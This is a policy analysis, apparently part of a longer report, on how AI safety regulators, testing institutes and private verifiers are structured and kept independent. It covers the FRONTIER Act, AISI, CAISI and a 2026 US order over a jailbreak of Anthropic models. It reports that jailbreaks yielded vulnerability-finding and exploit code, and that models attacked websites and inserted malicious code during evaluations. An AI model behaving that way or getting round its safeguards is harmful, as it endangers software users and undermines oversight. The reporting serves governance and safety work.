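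Much of the commission model remains legal. Congress could still create a multi-member commission with a technical staff and the power to license AI developers. It could fund the commission through industry fees, require a quorum for decisions and make members publish their reasons and dissents. It could also reserve seats for the minority party and give members long terms, although *Slaughter* has weakened both protections.

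A separate commission would also avoid a conflict of interest in the FRONTIER Act. The Commerce Department exists partly to promote American business, but the bill would have it restrict some of the most valuable American companies. Congress can still separate promotion from regulation after *Slaughter*, as it did for nuclear power, but a president who wanted faster AI development could put pressure on the commissioners.

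Other Democrats have proposed giving these powers to different departments. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, which has a Republican co-sponsor, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). That would avoid the conflict with Commerce's role in promoting business, but a cabinet secretary would still decide.

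Representative Pramila Jayapal wants a fee-funded National AI Charter Authority to license smaller AI companies and Congress to approve those worth $1 billion or more. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes this as a framework, not yet a bill. The plan would give Congress direct control over the largest companies, but members would have to judge individual developers with even less technical help than a cabinet secretary has.

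### Private verifiers as a substitute for independence

Supporters of IVOs think that private bodies could provide the independence that agencies have lost. In *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, Freedman argues that CAISI and competing IVOs should measure AI risks, and elected officials should separately decide what to do about them. If Congress, the states and the public could see the results, no administration could hide an inconvenient one. Freedman runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes this approach.

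Wilf-Townsend, a law professor, makes a more cautious version of the argument. A president can't dismiss the head of a private auditor, and the government would be involved mainly when it granted or reviewed licences. Private bodies can also pay more for scarce specialists and change their methods faster than an agency can. Outsiders could compare their findings with the government's claims about a model. He thinks this arrangement could help people who want stricter rules as well as those who want looser ones, since a president may be tempted to favour an AI company as well as to punish one.

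One objection is that auditors tend to please whoever pays them. Wilf-Townsend cites a study by Esther Duflo and colleagues in the Indian state of Gujarat, where firms chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically under-reported pollution. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them fixed fees from a common pool and monitored them better, the audit reports became more accurate and pollution fell.

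The FRONTIER Act includes something like the better monitoring, because the Under Secretary could order another assessment to check an IVO's findings. But each developer would choose and pay its own IVO, and the bill would not stop it from switching to a more lenient one. The bill forbids developers to tie their annual compliance auditors' pay to the results, but it leaves the rules on IVOs' conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary.

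The commercial pressure could be severe because few developers would qualify as very large. If there were five, an IVO that upset one of them would risk losing a fifth of its potential clients. Random assignment and a common fund would remove much of this pressure, and the Gujarat results are a good reason to write both into the bill.

Lawsuits would do little to deter bad work by IVOs. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. Without some immunity, perhaps nobody would take the job, since one disaster could bankrupt any auditor. But the bill would protect even an IVO that had been very careless. The main penalty for bad work would be losing its licence.

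That makes the government's control over licences more important. The Under Secretary, whom the Secretary could dismiss, could revoke an IVO's licence on the ground that its methods were obsolete, a judgement that outsiders would find hard to dispute. An IVO might therefore avoid findings that the department would dislike, much as a regulator can anticipate a minister's wishes. The bill repeatedly demands independence from the AI industry but not from the department. An annual report by the Government Accountability Office on the IVO market would also cover only independence from the industry. Wilf-Townsend suggests longer licences and a formal process for ending them, which would help.

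An administration could also ignore what IVOs found. A commenter on Freedman's article asked what would make an administration honour a measurement it disliked. Nothing in the FRONTIER Act would make it do so, but ignoring a finding would be more visible than it is now, because developers would have to publish redacted versions of the IVO's regular reports within 30 days. They would not have to publish the supplemental reports that an IVO writes when a risk suddenly increases, which an administration might most want to ignore.

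One remedy would be to require the Commerce Secretary to give reasons, as the European Commission must when it departs from its medicines experts' opinion. If the Secretary had to answer each emergency referral in writing and send the answer to Congress, ignoring an IVO would at least carry a political risk. The Secretary would still make the final decision. That also matters legally, because Wilf-Townsend sees signs that courts may revive limits on giving government power to private bodies.

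### Prospects in Congress

The House has not voted on the bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its introduction and referral to two committees, one for energy and commerce and one for science. Saxena reports that in September Obernolte told an industry conference that he hoped for a hearing in November and that the House could vote in December on a package recombining the pieces of the June draft.

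The bill's text may soon change. On 19 November Trahan published a new summary under which state laws more protective than the bill would not be preempted. States could then regulate some models below the federal threshold. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that she had not yet released the full text.

If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, having won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, is in line to chair the committee with main responsibility for the bill (Keith, 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*).

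President Trump may be a larger obstacle. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. In September he signed a voluntary accord with the heads of leading AI companies that relies partly on internal and external auditors. If Senate Republicans filibustered the bill, Democrats would need four Republican votes to pass it. Overriding a Trump veto would take 11 Republican votes in the Senate and up to 31 in the House if every member voted.

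## AI testing institutes at work

None of the AI safety regulators proposed in Britain, Australia and the United States is operating yet. The closest evidence of how they might work comes from the government bodies that already test frontier models, and from the US Commerce Secretary's June 2026 order, which took two of the most capable models offline. Britain's AISI and America's CAISI can test models but cannot stop them. The European Union's AI Office gained the power to do both in August 2026.

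### AISI and its ministers

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in 2023. It has no statute of its own, so ministers can change its name, remit or department without asking Parliament. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He told it to concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons rather than on bias or freedom of speech.

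Andy Burnham abolished AISI's parent department, DSIT, on his first day as prime minister in July 2026. He moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* reports that a new AI Taskforce joined it there. In September Jade Leung became both AISI's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Her double role gives the prime minister's staff an expert to ask, but it may make AISI's findings harder to separate from the government's policy.

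Ministers needed no technical knowledge to make these changes, and AISI's expertise doesn't seem to have slowed them. The changes may have put that expertise at risk. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, according to Raconteur. Gailmard and Patty's model also predicts this, but no figures on departures from AISI are public.

Ministers have funded AISI's expertise generously, with a budget of about £66 million a year according to Reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek news report. They have also let AISI publish awkward results. Its first public survey of frontier AI, based on two years of tests, found that testers could get around the safeguards of every system they tried, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that models had attacked websites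 and tried to insert malicious code during evaluations, which embarrassed both AISI and the developers.

AISI therefore seems to have what Ossege calls autonomy, the freedom to form its own opinion. Its influence on decisions is harder to see. DSIT said the survey was not intended to make policy recommendations, and without recommendations ministers have nothing to overrule. The clearest sign of influence so far is the published letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) sent Burnham on 29 November.

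### Access on loan

AISI can test models before release only because developers have agreed to share them. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes this as the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a Commons committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

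Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share their newest models with AISI until American officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners saw the models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. That is a reasonable motive, since people outside America could also use a model that can find flaws in American software.

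The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced on 12 October that AISI was again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, Infosecurity Magazine reports. Narayan had lobbied Washington for this, according to a Telegraph story summarised in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. He partly credited a summit with King Charles that brought together ministers and technology executives. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that he did not list all the models. He also warned that a country using someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

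Developers presumably share models with AISI partly because they get free testing from some of the best people in the field. But that expertise did not protect AISI's access when the US government objected, and AISI seems to have needed ministers to negotiate on its behalf. An institute that relies on ministers in this way has a further reason not to annoy its own government. Making AISI a statutory regulator would only partly help. Parliament could forbid companies to sell untested models in Britain, but the US government could still stop an American company from submitting one for testing, and British customers would then go without it.

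### The order against Fable and Mythos

In June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had to decide a technical question quickly, without a specialist regulator as an intermediary. Anthropic had just released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against misuse in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, to defend computer systems. The dispute was about a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets a model past its safeguards.

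| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on AI security |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Lutnick restricts both models; Anthropic withdraws them from all customers |
| 14 June | More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts send an open letter supporting Anthropic |
| 15 June | Anthropic's senior technical staff meet officials at the Commerce Department |
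| 26 June | The government lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the restrictions |

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms both results. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic gave the broader reason that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that he relied on a 2018 export control law that his department had never used in this way.

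Under the order, no foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model without a licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it shut off access for everyone. Export lawyers doubted that the law applied, because customers use such models remotely and the regulations don't cover remote access. The order lasted 18 days, which was too short for a court to settle the point.

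Anthropic accepted that the technique worked but disputed how much it mattered. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on the day of the order, complained that the letter contained no specific details and that officials had given the company only verbal evidence. It argued that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that treating such a narrow jailbreak as grounds for a recall would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process based on technical facts.

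Anthropic then repeated the experiment on other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight it tested, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If those results are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic has an enormous interest in the answer, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the tests, which makes the results more credible than a bare assurance.

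The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* gives a better argument for the order. Anthropic itself had decided that a version without strict safeguards was too dangerous for the public. If people could easily get past Fable's safeguards, the public effectively had that version. The argument is sound, but it depends on whether the jailbreak unlocked the dangerous abilities or only some routine ones, and Lutnick was poorly placed to know which on 12 June.

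He could still have been right to act before he knew, because a pause can end in two weeks and a successful attack on a power grid cannot be undone. But this reasoning supports the order against Fable much better than the order against Mythos. The jailbreak revealed little about Mythos, which had fewer safeguards to get around and whose users the company had already chosen.

### What CAISI did

CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing centre, was the obvious place for Lutnick to get advice. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it. After the order, CAISI tested both the original safeguards and an improved set. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The improved set blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests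 than the original.

The public knows about CAISI's finding only because the company it was testing announced it. Shortly before the order, officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by the Hindustan Times. Nobody outside government can therefore check whether CAISI attached reservations to its finding, or whether Lutnick consulted it before he acted.

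This silence was most harmful where people suspected other motives. The administration had already put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A published CAISI report from 12 June would have given outsiders some way to tell whether the administration was making a technical judgement or continuing that dispute.

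Lutnick got both a repaired safeguard and further commitments from Anthropic. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, report that the company agreed to work with the government on protocols and standards for its future models. It also promised government testers earlier access, staff and computing power. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to partners approved by the administration. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, quotes OpenAI's hope that such a process would not become "the long-term default". Once a minister has shown that he will use an uncertain power, companies may comply with his requests without his having to use it again.

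CAISI has also lost much of what independence it had. In April 2026 the White House asked its new director, a former Anthropic researcher who had started only days earlier, to resign. A successor left after a few months. CAISI has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence but still has no permanent head, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

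White House officials controlled CAISI's leadership, publications and reporting line without ever having to dispute a test result. They did so even though companies valued its expertise and OpenAI lobbied to preserve it. Working closer to the president could still bring CAISI more money and attention, as some people argue, and AISI's budget has not suffered from its place in central government.

### The European panel's second opinion

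The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, so it is not legally separate from the politicians who lead the Commission. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the Office, has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, test those models, restrict or withdraw them from the EU market, and fine the developers.

The EU's AI Act also provides for a scientific panel of outside experts, who must be independent of AI developers. The panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. Suppose the panel's members come to believe that a new model can help amateurs to make a dangerous virus, and the Office has taken no action:

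1. The panel can ask the Commission to obtain information from the developer if it needs more evidence.
2. It sends the Office an alert that sets out the facts and its reasons.
3. The Commission informs a board of member-state representatives and may then open an investigation, which can include testing the model or appointing outside experts to test it.
4. The Commission decides whether the developer must change or withdraw the model.

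A commissioner who can't follow the virology can still see that two groups of experts disagree. The alert is particularly useful against inaction, the weak point of ControlAI's British draft and of the FRONTIER Act. It also reaches national governments, which makes the warning harder to suppress.

The panel is weaker than the EU's medicines committee because the AI Act does not oblige the Commission to investigate after an alert, or to publish its reasons if it declines. The Commission also selects the panel's members, and the panel depends on it for confidential information. The Commission's enforcement powers are only four months old, so it is too early to tell how it will respond to unwelcome alerts.

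### An evaluator that only it can judge

Relins and Birks (2026), writing about British policing in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, identify a problem that a better testing body could make worse. A face-matching system does one job, so its makers can count how often it is wrong. But a general-purpose model might both summarise witness statements and sort reports of children at risk. There is no agreed standard for a correct summary, and a summary can mislead by leaving something out even if every sentence is true.

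Testing such a model for police work is therefore closer to original research than to inspection. Few people can do it, and individual police forces can't each hire them. Relins and Birks conclude that one independent national body should employ these experts and decide which uses may go ahead. They acknowledge that this body could become the only one able to check its own evaluations. A police minister who doubted its findings would have nobody else to ask. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the body would have real authority over the minister's decisions, however the law divided formal authority between them.

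Relins and Birks cite AISI's 2024 statement that evaluations could not provide confident assurance of a system's safety. An evaluator has to choose which dangers to test for, how hard to look for them, and when to stop. Experts could reasonably disagree about these choices, and a minister would not know they had been made.

The argument needs adjusting for frontier models, because developers understand their own systems at least as well as any government does. Anthropic produced the most detailed public criticism of the evidence against Fable. Too few people can judge an evaluator and have no stake in the result.

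Relins and Birks want the body to publish its methods, findings and reasoning in enough detail for researchers, journalists and police professionals to find mistakes. AISI does some of this. CAISI's experience shows that publication is worth little when officials can stop it with an instruction. A promise to disclose may not be enough either. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the National Cyber Director's office declined to hand over key documents on its voluntary testing scheme after reaching an agreement in September with a non-profit that had sued for information.

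A legal duty to publish would be stronger, but it would need exceptions for tests still in use and for working jailbreaks, which criminals could use. Most of these exceptions could be temporary. A tester could release a jailbreak once the developer had blocked it, and a test once it was no longer in use. Someone other than the minister should decide when each delay ends.

A second testing body can check results that are too sensitive to publish. Suppose one evaluator misses a dangerous ability 20% of the time. If a second is equally good and makes its mistakes independently, both will miss the ability 4% of the time. But if half of each body's misses come from a blind spot they share, both will miss it about 11% of the time. A second institute that hires from the same few companies and uses the same methods as the first is therefore a much weaker check than it appears to be.

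AISI and CAISI both examined Fable's safeguards. CAISI's researchers reportedly called them extraordinarily strong, but CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that AISI found a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Both accounts could be right. AISI's earlier survey found that the time needed to break a model's safeguards rose from minutes to several hours between generations, so safeguards that last for hours may be strong by the field's standards and still not secure. A minister who heard from only one institute would probably miss that distinction.

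The US request in September showed how easily American testers could lose AISI as a rival. If the US government decides when AISI may see a model, AISI cannot check the American testers' verdict when it matters most.

**Outside panels.** Outside experts help only if the minister believes them. Anthropic asked the security researcher Katie Moussouris to review Amazon's findings. According to an Axios report relayed by Fortune (2026), an unnamed source said the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat" and suggested that involving her may have helped bring on the order. This is one anonymous account, but officials would plausibly distrust an expert chosen by the company they were investigating.

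A standing panel avoids some of that suspicion because its members are in place before anyone knows which company will be in trouble. CNAS, a Washington think tank, proposes a similar arrangement inside government, in which CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, try them on other companies' models and grade their severity. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google that overlaps a good deal with CNAS's proposal. Both cover how many kinds of task a jailbreak unlocks and whether it goes beyond what other tools already offer. But if governments adopt the companies' scale, the developers will have written the standard for judging their own failures.

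AI tools could help more than any of these by making checking faster and cheaper, because the expertise gap is partly a matter of time and money. An AI system could rerun an institute's tests, recalculate its statistics and list the objections the institute had not answered, within the thirty days a minister might have. In the earlier numerical example, a minister who understood three drafts in ten got three times as much benefit from a veto as one who understood one in ten.

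Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, suggests treating such tools roughly as American courts treat expert agencies, checking their procedure and reasons instead of redoing the science. He would leave important decisions, such as how much risk to accept, with an accountable person. He also hopes researchers will be able to inspect an AI system's reasoning more directly than they can inspect an official's.

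Relins and Birks are much more sceptical. They cite research in which the reasons models gave for their answers often did not match what had produced those answers. In another experiment, with 19 models and nearly 77,000 people, changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A minister who can't check an institute's forty-page evaluation also can't check an AI critique of the same length, which may be better written than the evaluation.

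Their objection is strongest when a model is asked for a verdict, and much weaker when the tool produces something a person can check. If it reports that an institute counted the same test twice, an ordinary civil servant can compare the two entries. If it reports that a weaker model can write the same exploit code, a technician can run the code. A tool like this could have tested Anthropic's main claim about Fable within days of the order. The government would have had to choose the tool carefully, because the best models for the job come from the companies under investigation and their competitors.
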